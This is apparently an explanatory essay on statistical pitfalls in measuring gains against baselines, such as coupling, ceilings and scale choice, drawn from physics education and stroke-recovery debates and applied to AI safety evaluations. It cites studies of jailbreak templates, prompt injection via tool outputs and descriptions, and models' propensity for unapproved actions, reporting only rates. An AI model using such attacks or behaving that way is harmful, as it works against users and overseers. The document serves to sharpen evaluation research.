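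The relation also failed to hold on other questions. Jenkins and Cardei repeated the test, with an informed writer, on 40 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark and 40 about event counts from the conflict database ACLED. They regressed each model's update slope on its starting error, so a positive coefficient means that models with larger starting errors improved more. The coefficient was +0.131 for Manifold, -0.195 for ForecastBench and +0.273 for ACLED. Three of their nine preregistered predictions failed, and all three were about this relation. The ceiling is the same for all three sets of questions, so it cannot explain the change of sign. Differences in how evenly the models used their headroom might explain it, or it might be chance. A safety researcher who finds that weaker models gain more on one set of harmful requests has the same reason to repeat the test on another set.

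### Normalized gain

The share of headroom used resembles normalized gain, a measure that physics teachers have used for decades. In 1998 Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared test scores from before and after 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The normalized gain of a course is the average gain divided by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (score after - score before) / (100 - score before).

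Across the courses, the score before teaching had a correlation of -0.49 with raw gain and +0.55 with the final score, but only +0.02 with normalized gain. Hake took this as support for using normalized gain to compare courses whose students started with very different knowledge. Normalized gain averaged 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses with a lot of discussion and immediate feedback.

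On a safety score, normalized gain is the relative reduction in the harm rate. The safe rate is 100 minus the harm rate, so the numerator, the gain in the safe rate, equals the drop in the harm rate, and the denominator, the largest possible gain, equals the initial harm rate. In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's 2025 study of prompt injection, the safe rate rose by 64.5 of a possible 73.2 points, which is the 88.1% relative reduction they reported. Their claim that relative reductions were similar across models means that normalized gain did not depend on the baseline.

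Hake's correlation of +0.02 describes those courses and is not a general property of the measure. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) examined 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and concluded that normalized gain favors groups with high starting scores. They also cite an earlier study that found the opposite bias.

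In *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, Zu (2026) assumes that the expected final score is a linear function of the starting score, and derives when normalized gain rises, falls or stays level as the starting score increases. When each model's harm rate after an intervention is plotted against its rate before, the relative reduction is the same at every baseline only if the line through the points passes through the origin.

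Zu reports a finding by Navarrete and collaborators that measurement error alone can make normalized gain appear to depend on the starting score. Suppose an intervention halves every model's true harm rate, the average falls from 40% to 20%, and the reliability of the baselines is 0.8. The line relating true rates after the intervention to true rates before it has a slope of 0.5 and passes through zero, but noise in the baselines gives the measured line a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 4%. Models measured at 60% before the intervention will average 28% after it, a reduction of 53%. Models measured at 20% will average 12%, a reduction of 40%. The intervention seems to work better on the less safe models even in relative terms, although it had the same relative effect on all of them.

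Dividing by headroom can also reverse a comparison. A fall in harm rate from 80% to 40% is larger in points than a fall from 20% to 4%, but smaller as a share of the starting rate. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) measured how models unlearn decisions. The gains of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared unfavorably in every configuration after subtracting the starting value, but favorably after dividing by headroom. The paper reports both results without choosing between them.

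*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses normalized gain, which it calls "headroom-closed", to test whether a model's self-training helped most with its weakest skill. It also compares that skill with a control skill that started about as low, and credits the weakness itself only if the weakest skill closed more headroom than the control. A safety study could use a similar control by including two groups of models with similar baselines but different training.

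### Gain and baseline from separate tests

Dividing by headroom leaves the baseline's measurement error in both the gain and the number it is compared with. Measuring the baseline more than once can remove that error. Jenkins and Cardei took a similar approach when testing whether models that move toward the truth early also finish with better forecasts. Their main measure of early movement started from the no-context forecast, which was also the baseline in the analysis. They then repeated the analysis using only the movement between the two middle levels of context, which shares no measurements with the baseline or the final score. Early movement still predicted a smaller final error.

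Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, used separate measurements throughout their comparison of strong and weak models. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, and the gain is the model's accuracy with this prompt minus its accuracy when it answers directly. The study tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and 28 of them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each condition ran under 24 prompt templates that varied the wording and layout. To test whether gains depend on ability, the researchers took each model's gain from one template and its baseline accuracy from another.

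Suppose the wording of one template happens to confuse a model. The model's direct answers get worse on that template, so its gain there goes up. If the baseline on the horizontal axis comes from a different template, the confusing wording doesn't lower it, so the wording scatters the points up and down without tilting the line. This applies Chiolero and colleagues' design with two baseline readings to prompts. Noise in the plotted baseline can still flatten a real slope.

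Every template used the same questions, so testing with new templates does not remove the chance error that comes from the choice of questions. At an accuracy of 30%, the 398 questions from MATH-500 leave a standard error of about 2 points, which is small compared with the variation among these models. Template noise was also small, since stable differences accounted for 95% to 99% of the variance in gains across models, depending on the benchmark. Chance error would therefore probably have distorted these slopes only a little, and the definition of the baseline mattered far more.

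To measure a baseline without chain-of-thought, researchers usually ask the model to answer directly. Many models reason in writing anyway, so their baseline already includes part of the effect of chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues compared this requested baseline with a forced one, in which they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut the answer off after at most 16 tokens (a few words). The slopes below give the change in gain, in points, for each extra point of baseline accuracy.

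| Benchmark | Gain over requested baseline | Gain over forced baseline | Forced gain plotted against requested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | -0.320 | 0.343 | 0.171 |
| MATH-500 | 0.033 | 1.066 | 0.585 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.325 | 0.823 | 0.674 |

On MATH-500, chain-of-thought seems to help weak and strong models about equally when the baseline is requested, and to help strong models much more when it is forced. The 95% interval for the difference, -1.501 to -0.427, excludes zero. But the first two columns differ in both the gain and the horizontal axis, because each gain is plotted against its own baseline. The last column plots the forced gain on the same horizontal axis as the requested gain. This shrinks the difference on MATH-500 from 1.033 to 0.552, so roughly half the contrast comes from the gain itself and the rest from the change of axis. The interval for the smaller difference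 still excludes zero.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which the study tested separately with its reasoning mode off, shows how a strong model can seem to gain almost nothing from chain-of-thought. When asked for only the final answer on MATH-500, it still wrote a long answer 79% of the time. Its gain from chain-of-thought was 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one. If long answers already contain the benefit, the gain over the requested baseline should be about 21% of 16.0 points, or 3.4, which is close to the measured 2.7.

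A safety baseline can contain part of the intervention in the same way. Some models may already remind themselves of safety rules before answering, or run behind a developer's own safety prompt. An added instruction then repeats what is already there, and the small gain is weak evidence of how the instruction would work on a model without those safeguards. More prompts or separate templates would not fix this, because it is not a chance error. The right baseline also depends on the decision. For a team deciding whether to add the instruction to an existing product, it is the product as it runs today.

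Separate baselines also help when researchers compare one gain with another. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined whether 18 further-trained versions of two small mathematics models had improved on the same problems. If the versions share one baseline measurement, a baseline score that is too low by chance raises every version's gain on that problem, so the versions seem to agree more than they do. Using a shared baseline, Duan estimated from the versions' agreement the highest correlation that any predictor could reach with the average gain, which was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other. When the two sides of each comparison used different baseline answers, the estimates fell to 0.80 and 0.84. Part of the fall may come from noisier baselines, since for one base model each new baseline used 64 answers per problem instead of 256. Most of the agreement remained. Similarly,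 if two safety instructions seem to help the same models and both gains are measured against one baseline run, some of the agreement comes from that run's errors.

### Six datasets and 720 rearrangements

In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) tried to predict which AI agent runs would fail. The baseline was a simple statistical model that used only the size of a run, such as its number of steps. The gain was the improvement from adding information about which earlier steps each step had relied on. Zhao scored predictions by the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk estimate than a successful one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Across six datasets, baseline scores ranged from 0.619 to 0.765, and only the three datasets with the lowest baselines had positive gains. The correlation between baseline and gain was -0.66.

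Zhao recognized that the gain is calculated by subtracting the same baseline that orders the datasets, and used a permutation test to check the correlation between the two. The test keeps each dataset's baseline in place, reassigns the six combined scores (run size plus the added information) among the datasets, and recalculates the gains and their correlation with the baselines. Zhao used all 720 possible arrangements, and the observed correlation was typical of the results (p = 0.56). Based on the printed scores, the rearrangements should give an average correlation of around -0.75, so the observed correlation was slightly weaker than subtracting the baseline alone tends to produce.

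The shuffled columns in the example of five invented models did the same thing once. Both procedures test the hypothesis that follow-up scores are unrelated to baselines. Neither tests whether every dataset gained equally, which would require an estimate of the noise in each score. Other results in the paper make equal gains doubtful. When Zhao resampled the tasks, the interval for the gain was +0.084 to +0.217 on the dataset SWE-Gym and -0.028 to -0.003 on tau2-bench. The choice of baseline mattered here too, since SWE-Gym's gain fell from +0.142 to -0.006 when the baseline used run size more flexibly.

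A p-value of 0.56 also does not show that the scores were unrelated. The printed baselines and combined scores correlate at 0.31, and with only six datasets, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Zhao concludes that this design cannot separate a real effect from the coupling. For a safety instruction tested on many models, the same permutation test would probably give a small p-value, because models that were safer before the instruction usually remain safer with it. That would rule out unrelated scores, but it would not show that the instruction helps some models more than others.

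## Recovery after stroke: what a scale with a maximum does to gains

Extra answers and a second baseline run help with noise, but not with a score that has reached the end of its scale. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (Tanboga, 2026), a review of trials that compare heart procedures with imitation ones, gives an example in which three patients truly improve by 15 points on a scale that stops at 100. The patients who start at 40 and 80 show gains of 15 points, but the patient who starts at 95 shows a gain of only 5. Tanboga calls the smaller gain a property of the measurement, since the third patient improved as much as the others.

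We know the true improvement in that example, but stroke researchers don't know it for their patients. For years they have argued over whether a well-known pattern in their data comes from biology alone or partly from the maximum score on a scale.

### The 70% rule

A stroke often leaves one arm weak. Clinicians rate the arm with the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, which adds up scores for individual movements to a maximum of 66. The points a patient is missing soon after the stroke are that patient's headroom, which stroke researchers call initial impairment. In 2008, Prabhakaran and colleagues reported that most patients regain about 70% of it within three to six months. Kundert, Goldsmith and colleagues (2019), in *What the Proportional Recovery Rule Is (and Is Not)*, trace the idea to this formula:

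gain = 0.7 × (66 - baseline) + 0.4.

The formula predicts a gain of about 35 points for a patient who starts at 16 and about 7 for one who starts at 56. The researchers derived it from a regression with four predictors by holding lesion volume, age and time between tests at their averages. They had already removed the outliers, mostly patients with severe impairment who recovered much less than 70% and who later became known as non-fitters.

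Other groups soon reported the same pattern, which became known as the proportional recovery rule. Zarahn and colleagues found it in 30 patients. Winters and colleagues found that 146 of their 211 patients followed the rule. Among those 146, recovery predicted from the baseline explained 94% of the variance in actual recovery. *Proportional Motor Recovery After Stroke* (Stinear, Byblow and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to patients with brain hemorrhages or previous strokes. Researchers also reported proportional recovery in language and attention, and in rats. But the proportion varied more than the 70% figure suggests. Kundert and colleagues estimated 85% from the points in Winters's published chart, and Zarahn's model divided patients into three groups that regained 55%, 81% and 93%.

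The strength of the relation was worrying, because if the first score determines nearly all of a patient's recovery, therapy can't be making much difference.

### Three objections

*Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) and *Taking Proportional Out of Stroke Recovery* (Hawe, Scott and Dukelow, 2019) appeared on the same day in December 2018. The second is cited by the date of its printed issue. The two critiques raised three objections between them.

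The first is mathematical coupling. Even unrelated baselines and follow-ups give a correlation of -0.71 between baseline and gain. Defenders of the rule had replied that two scores from the same patient are seldom unrelated. Hope and colleagues answered that a correlation with the gain can mislead even when the scores are related. Adding the predicted gain to the baseline gives a predicted follow-up score, which correlates with the actual follow-up no better than the baseline alone did. The rule can therefore explain 94% of the variance in recovery without explaining 94% of the variance in final scores. In the same group of patients, Goldsmith and colleagues later found that it explained only 35% of the variance in final scores.

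The second objection is compression. As patients improve, their scores crowd together near 66. Hope and colleagues measure this with the variability ratio, the standard deviation of the follow-up scores divided by that of the baselines. Its square is k, the ratio of variances in the general formula for corr(B, G). When k is below 1, the formula sets a limit on how weak the correlation can be:

weakest corr(B, G) = -√(1 - k).

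If follow-up scores are half as spread out as baseline scores, k is 0.25 and the correlation must lie between -0.87 and -1, however well the baseline predicts the follow-up.

The next table applies this limit to three sets of patients, excluding non-fitters, that Goldsmith and colleagues reanalyzed. The values of k, the correlations between baseline and follow-up, and the explained variance are theirs. The other two columns are calculated from the formulas.

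| Patients | k | Correlation of baseline and follow-up | Weakest possible correlation of baseline and gain | Actual correlation of baseline and gain | Variance in final scores explained by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinear and Byblow | 0.39 | 0.73 | -0.78 | -0.79 | 55% |
| Winters | 0.07 | 0.59 | -0.96 | -0.97 | 35% |
| Zarahn | 0.13 | 0.75 | -0.93 | -0.95 | 56% |

Given how far the scores bunched together, the famous correlation of -0.97 could hardly have been weaker, so it adds almost no information. A study of language recovery has a related problem. Its correlation between baseline and gain was about -0.9, and its variability ratio was about 0.48. Hope and colleagues point out that these two figures are consistent with a correlation between baseline and follow-up of either 0.78 or zero.

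Scores can bunch together without any proportional recovery. In each of 1,000 simulations, Hope and colleagues drew 1,000 baselines evenly from 0 to 65, added 33 points to each, and capped the results at 66. Baseline and gain correlated at -0.90, although every simulated patient's true gain was the same. Shuffling the follow-up scores among the patients still gave a correlation of -0.88. A straight line through the unshuffled data has a slope of about 0.5, so a researcher could easily report that these patients regain half of what they lost.

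The third objection is to removing non-fitters. Across all 30 of Zarahn's patients, baseline and gain correlated at -0.49. Removing seven non-fitters changed that to -0.95, while the correlation between baseline and follow-up fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75. The rule looked far stronger, but baseline scores predicted final scores no better than before. In another study, of 76 patients, the published figures imply a correlation of only -0.05 between baseline and gain for the full sample. The study reported proportional recovery only in a subsample.

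Random numbers can also produce the rule. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* (Chong, Wang and Stinear, 2023) reports that Hawe and colleagues generated random scores in which nobody got worse and nobody exceeded 66. The resulting slope was 0.5, because a patient missing 40 points can gain anything from 0 to 40, which averages 20, or half of the missing points.

Lohse, Hawe and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations for drawing conclusions about recovery*, then added the removal step. In data from 373 real patients, the slope of gain on initial impairment was 0.42 for everyone and 0.77 for the 254 who fitted the rule. The researchers kept the real pattern of baselines, replaced the gains with random ones, and used a clustering program to split the simulated patients into two groups. They kept the group with the larger average gain, as a study of the rule would. Across the simulations,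 the slope in that group averaged 0.78, and in 54% of them it was at least as steep as the real one.

The clustering steepens the line because severely impaired patients can fall far below it but not far above it. Removing those far below leaves mostly large gains at the severe end. The same could happen in a comparison of AI models if researchers excluded unsafe models that an instruction failed to help and then fitted a line to the rest.

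### What the defenders answered

Goldsmith and colleagues accept that the correlation between baseline and gain is a poor summary and that zero is the wrong value to test it against. They recommend reporting k and the correlation between baseline and follow-up separately. A k other than 1 suggests recovery depended on the baseline in some way, and a positive correlation shows the baseline helps predict the final score. In all three groups of patients, the 95% intervals excluded 1 for k and 0 for the correlation.

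A low k can still result from either proportional recovery or a ceiling. k is 1 exactly when Oldham's correlation is zero, so it has the same weakness near the end of a scale, as Goldsmith and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore compared how well five models predicted final scores. They fitted the models to a random 80% of the patients, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times. One model predicted the same gain for everyone, up to the maximum score of 66, and another was the proportional rule. Two allowed curved relations, and the last predicted the same final score for everyone.

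Goldsmith and colleagues first tried the method on simulated patients with equal gains and a ceiling on scores, and it correctly favored the equal-gain model. On all three sets of real patients, that model predicted worse than the alternatives. The proportional rule did about as well as the two curves, and they preferred it because it is simpler. This is good evidence that equal gains don't explain these patients' recovery, but it doesn't establish that recovery follows a straight line.

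They also responded to the random simulations. Lohse and colleagues had compared slopes, but two sets of points can have the same slope and scatter around it very differently. Random recovery would spread patients across all the available space below the maximum, whereas Winters's patients formed two distinct groups. A test of how tightly the points clustered rejected random recovery (p < 0.001).

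Non-fitters can sometimes be identified without looking at how they recovered. In the Stinear and Byblow data, researchers classified patients by whether a magnetic pulse to the brain produced a response in the weak arm, a sign that the nerve pathway still works. Chong and colleagues report that this test identified fitters with 85% accuracy and non-fitters with 91%. For AI models, the equivalent would be to group them by something known in advance, such as whether they had received safety training.

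### Two regressions with the same errors

Chong and colleagues argue that coupling between true scores is only a matter of notation. Suppose the follow-up score depends on the baseline like this:

follow-up = b × baseline + c + error.

Subtracting the baseline from both sides gives

gain = (b - 1) × baseline + c + error.

The slope of gain against initial impairment is 1 - b, where b is the slope of follow-up against baseline. For example, if patients regain 70% of what they lost, 30% of the initial differences between them remain. The equations for gain and follow-up have identical errors, so they predict a patient's final score equally well.

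This explains how the same rule could account for 94% of the variance in one analysis and 35% in another. In Winters's data, gains varied much more than final scores did, so the same prediction errors made up about 6% of the variance in gains and 65% of the variance in final scores. Chong and colleagues accept that readers can wrongly take the larger percentage to mean smaller errors, and suggest reporting the average error as well. For a safety intervention, that would be the average difference, in percentage points, between predicted and measured harm rates.

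They accept that coupling matters when it involves measurement error. In one of their simulations, true recovery was unrelated to the baseline, and the baseline errors had half the range of the true scores. Baseline and gain still correlated at about -0.2. They expect the errors in real stroke data to be smaller than those in the simulation.

Their answer on ceilings is less convincing. They argue that a patient who reaches 66 has recovered everything the scale measures, so the rule holds on that scale. They add that people seldom end up better than they were before the stroke. Assuming no decline, someone who starts at 10 has 57 possible final scores, while someone who starts at 60 has only seven. They therefore see compression as a natural part of recovery that needs no correction.

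That is reasonable if 66 means full recovery, but Chong and colleagues acknowledge that patients with a perfect score may still have impairments that the scale misses. A harm rate of zero is ambiguous in the same way. A model that refuses all 200 harmful requests in a test can't do better on those requests, but it might still comply with a more cleverly worded one. Whether any harm is left to prevent depends on whether we care about those 200 requests or the model's behavior in general.

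### What each side conceded

*eLife* published the peer reviews of the paper by Goldsmith and colleagues. Two of the reviewers had co-written the critique by Hope and colleagues. One of them, Howard Bowman, objected to the first version because equal gains with a ceiling could produce the same values of k and the same correlations. The journal rejected that version. Goldsmith and colleagues replied that equal gains would need to be about 35 points in one dataset and 45 in another, which would bring nearly all mildly and moderately affected patients to the maximum. That did not match the data. They also added the equal-gain model to their comparison, and Bowman then wrote that they had "convincingly countered" the objection.

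Thomas Hope, another reviewer, wrote that the critics had never claimed the rule was irrelevant, and they do write in their paper that they are not calling it wrong. Hope remained skeptical of the percentages of variance explained, because the analysis included patients who started close to the maximum. *Bringing proportional recovery into proportion*, an earlier study by Bonkhoff, Hope and colleagues whose authors included several of the critics, had left such patients out. In that study, the rule was still among the best predictors, but it explained only 21% of the variance in final scores, compared with 35% to 56% in the later analysis.

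The defenders also made concessions. Goldsmith and colleagues agree that the Fugl-Meyer scale is too coarse near the top and that researchers need a finer measure. Chong and colleagues call proportional recovery valid but "not particularly groundbreaking", and see no need to keep demonstrating it in new groups of patients.

Both sides now accept a real but weaker relation in the patients they studied, though other patients may differ. In a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, more than half of the patients reached the maximum score. Goldsmith and colleagues note that those data resemble their simulation of equal gains with a ceiling, but they criticize the study for including few severely affected patients.

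### The same level or the same ceiling

Suppose a safety instruction makes every model equally safe. The least safe models gain the most because they had the furthest to go. The slope of gain on baseline is -1, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it as coupling, because the effect is real. But an instruction that helps all models equally can produce the same scores if the test is so easy that every model reaches the maximum.

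The invented models below show the problem. With the instruction, every model has a safe rate of 100% on the standard test. The harder test uses more persuasive requests, which lower every model's score by 40 points. The last two columns show two possible results on the harder test. In one, the instruction adds 40 points to every model's underlying safety. In the other, it brings all models to the same level, just high enough to score 100% on the standard test.

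| Model | Standard baseline | Standard follow-up | Standard gain | Harder baseline | Harder follow-up, equal gains | Harder follow-up, same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | +40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 100 | +30 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 100 | +20 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 100 | +10 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

No analysis of the standard test, including plotting follow-up against baseline or converting to log-odds, can distinguish the two cases, because all four follow-up scores are identical in both. The harder test can distinguish them. The original differences between the models reappear on it if the gains were equal, but the models still score the same if the instruction made them equally safe.

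The harder test must also leave room at the bottom of the scale. If it lowered scores by 70 points instead of 40, model A would start at 0% and its gain would look like 30 points instead of 40. It is safer to use requests with a wide range of difficulty. Totals can also hide ceilings. Hope and colleagues point out that each item on the Fugl-Meyer scale has its own maximum, so some items may already be at their maximum while the total is still well below 66. Similarly, a model with an average safe rate of 85% may already be at 100% in half of the test's categories.

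Even without a new test, the distribution of follow-up scores gives some evidence about whether a ceiling limited them. A ceiling is likely if many scores are exactly 100%, but a limit at 100% can't have cut off the totals if they cluster around 85% with none at the maximum. In *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* (2025), patients whose arm muscles responded to brain stimulation improved from an average of 48.8 points to 61, close to the maximum, and their standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 9.5. Patients without a response improved from 17.2 to only 33.5, and their standard deviation rose from 19.1 to 25.5. Scores converged only in the group that ended near the maximum. This fits a ceiling, but the groups also differed biologically, so the convergence may be real.

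Repeated runs help show whether the remaining differences are noise. If the differences are much larger than the standard error and the models rank in the same order on every run, the models are not equally safe. At a hard ceiling, every run gives 100%, so repeated runs can't show how the models rank.

Taking measurements between the first and last tests can also help. Lohse and colleagues recommend more than two time points, and cite a study by van der Vliet and colleagues that averaged 6.1 measurements per patient and found five patterns of recovery. For a model receiving extra safety training, researchers could test versions saved at several stages of that training. If the training helps all models equally, their scores should rise in parallel until the safest ones reach the maximum. If it makes them equally safe, the gaps between their scores should start to close before any model reaches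 the maximum. A more elaborate statistical model cannot replace these extra measurements. Goldsmith and colleagues show that estimating a separate starting point and slope for each patient from only two scores reproduces the correlation of -0.71 between unrelated scores.

Removing scores at the maximum from existing data is risky. Hope and colleagues found that it worked in their simulation, where every patient gained exactly 33 points. But when gains vary, the patients who start high and stay below the maximum are the ones who gained least, so removing the other high starters creates a spurious negative slope. Leaving out models with high baselines avoids that bias but also removes the safest models from the comparison. The equal-gain model used by Goldsmith and colleagues keeps every patient and treats a score of 66 as "66 or higher", because the test can't measure anything above 66.

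These checks also help with the prompt-injection study by Ramakrishnan and Balaji. With the defenses in place, the five attack types converged on similar success rates above zero, so a hard floor can't explain the convergence. But the 847 attacks were fixed in advance, and stronger ones might reveal differences between attack types or models that these could not.

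## Twelve models under attack: percentage points, ratios and odds

The choice between percentage points, ratios and log-odds can affect whether an intervention seems to have a stronger effect on less safe models, even when no score reaches 0% or 100%.

### Twelve models, two tests

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received 400 plain harmful requests, then the same 400 requests inside published attack templates. The templates make models less safe, so every gain is negative, and this section uses the rise in harm rate instead. The arithmetic is the same as for a safety instruction.

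| Model | Harm rate, plain | Harm rate, templates | Rise in points | Harm rate multiplied by | Safe rate multiplied by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 3.9 | 0.42 | 2.23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 5.8 | 0.54 | 2.39 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 6.8 | 0.63 | 2.39 |
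| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 5.3 | 0.78 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 2.06 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 | 5.2 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

Pal reports the rates and the rises, and the two columns of ratios are calculated from the rates. Across the twelve models, the rise ranges from 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points, nearly an eightfold difference, but only from 1.73 to 2.90 in log-odds.

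The baseline harm rate correlates at 0.92 with the rise in percentage points. On average, a model that starts one point higher rises by about three points more. Neither noise in the baseline nor subtracting the baseline to compute the rise can explain this, because both make the correlation more negative. With 400 requests per model, the baselines have a reliability of about 0.95, so noise alone would give a slope of about -0.05. Subtraction alone, with unrelated scores of equal variance, would give a correlation of -0.71.

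The percentage scale explains the correlation of 0.92 between a model's baseline and its rise in percentage points. If the templates had raised every model's log-odds by 2.17, the average of the twelve increases, a model starting at 1.8% would have risen by 12 points and one starting at 16.8% by 47. The correlation across the twelve models would have been 0.97, so the observed 0.92 is no evidence that the templates affected the log-odds of some models more than others.

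The baseline harm rate also correlates with the rise in log-odds, at 0.62 (or 0.68 if the baseline is in log-odds too). With only twelve models, the 95% interval for 0.62 runs from 0.07 to 0.88. In Pal's comparison by size, the average rise was 2.33 for the six models with fewer than 8 billion parameters and 2.00 for the six larger ones. The gap of 0.33 has an interval of 0.0 to 0.7.

The rises are also imprecise. Their standard errors range from 0.17 for the models with the highest baselines to 0.41 for those with the lowest, because 1.8% of 400 requests is about seven harmful answers. A chi-squared test of whether all twelve rises are equal, using those standard errors, gives 18.7 on 11 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.07). Qwen2.5-0.5B alone contributes more than half of that total. The p-value is approximate because the test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both are to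 the same requests.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here, the templates and the model would interact if the templates' effect depended on the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that many interactions exist only on the scale the researcher happened to use.

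Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which people in two conditions try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall falls further in one condition, but this does not establish that people forget faster there. Psychologists care about the probability of recall because it reflects the quality of the information in memory, and they rarely know how one translates into the other. Loftus drew four possible translations. Under two of them, quality also fell further in the condition where recall fell further. Under another it fell equally in both, and under the last it fell further in the other condition. Under all four, the same condition had the better memory, and memory declined over time.

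Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, make the same point with a driving example they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometer trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or time, and neither scale is wrong. They call an interaction removable if a change of scale that keeps values in the same order can make it disappear. They also surveyed textbooks, articles, students and faculty, and found that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus described it.

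Rescaling cannot remove a crossover, in which the order of the models reverses. But when researchers test several models with and without a single intervention, and every model moves in the same direction with no two tying or changing places, there is always some scale on which they all move by the same amount. That scale may be one that nobody would choose for other reasons. Even so, the claim that "the intervention works better on less safe models" is incomplete until we name the scale.

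In Pal's data, every model moves in the same direction, and only three of the 66 pairs of models change order, all among Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the largest reversal, Gemma-2-2B starts 5.0 points above Qwen2.5-0.5B and finishes 5.6 points below it. Those differences are about 2.0 and 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real crossover when there are 66 pairs to choose from.

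Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer crossover in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They tested 13 models as agents and put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack success rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6% and lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. No rescaling that preserves order can turn a rise and a fall into equal changes. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order, although chance may have reversed some of the closer pairs.

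Sakib and colleagues also found a very strong interaction in a logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds. That result alone would show only that the effects differ in log-odds, but the reversals show that they differ on every scale. The safety prompt in *MCP-SafetyBench* helped some models and harmed others, so its effects would also differ on every scale if the changes were larger than the noise.

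### Counting harmful answers or safe ones

Ratios seem like a natural way to allow for different starting points. We can divide the harm rate with templates by the plain harm rate, or the safe rate with templates by the plain safe rate. In Pal's data, the two ratios support opposite conclusions.

Measured by the harm ratio, the templates affected Qwen2.5-72B most of all twelve models, multiplying its harm rate by 7.0, and Gemma-2-2B least, multiplying its harm rate by 3.9. But Qwen2.5-72B kept 89% of its safe answers and Gemma-2-2B kept only 42%, so by the safe ratio Qwen2.5-72B is among the three least affected models and Gemma-2-2B is among the three most affected. The baseline correlates with the harm ratio at -0.71, so the safer models seem to be more affected. (Unrelated scores give the same number by coincidence.) The baseline correlates with the safe ratio at -0.94, and a lower safe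 ratio means more damage, so by this measure the less safe models are more affected.

Part of the problem is that the harm ratio's maximum depends on the baseline, as Pal points out. A harm rate that starts at 16.8% can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by a factor of at most about 6. For a model that starts at 1.8%, the limit is about 56.

In 1958, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed a way to choose between the ratios. She suggested comparing the rates of bad outcomes if a treatment lowers their risk, and the rates of good outcomes if it raises that risk. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, explain when this works. If a treatment prevents a fixed share of the bad outcomes that would otherwise happen, whatever their cause, it multiplies every group's risk by the same number. A filter that stops 88% of attacks before any model reads them would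 do this, producing the kind of uniform relative reduction that Ramakrishnan and Balaji reported.

For a treatment that does harm, the equivalent assumption is that it turns a fixed share of good outcomes bad. The safe ratio would then be the same for every model, but in Pal's data it ranges from 0.33 to 0.92. If the templates never made a harmful answer safe, they turned 67% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's safe answers harmful, but only 8% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Under Sheps's rule, the safe ratio is the one to use here, but the templates don't turn a fixed share of safe answers harmful, as a constant ratio would require.

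The odds ratio is the harm ratio divided by the safe ratio. For Qwen2.5-72B that is 7.0 divided by 0.89, or 7.9, and the logarithm of 7.9 is the 2.06 rise in log-odds in the table. Counting safe answers instead of harmful ones reverses the sign of this change but not its size.

### The case for odds and the case for points

In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue for odds ratios over differences in percentage points. They measured how features of a situation, such as a conflict between the AI's goal and its user's, change how often 23 language models do things that people would not approve of. Changes from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but they consider the first far more significant. In log-odds, the first change is 1.65 and the second is 0.16. Changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33%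 to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and Järviniemi and colleagues think a good measure should treat them as about equal.

They have this preference because they want to learn about a model's underlying tendencies, and a rare behavior that becomes five times as common is a strong clue about what drives it. Someone who has to deal with the consequences might care more about the number of harmful answers. For every 1,000 requests, an increase from 1% to 2% adds 10 harmful answers, and an increase from 33% to 50% adds about 170.

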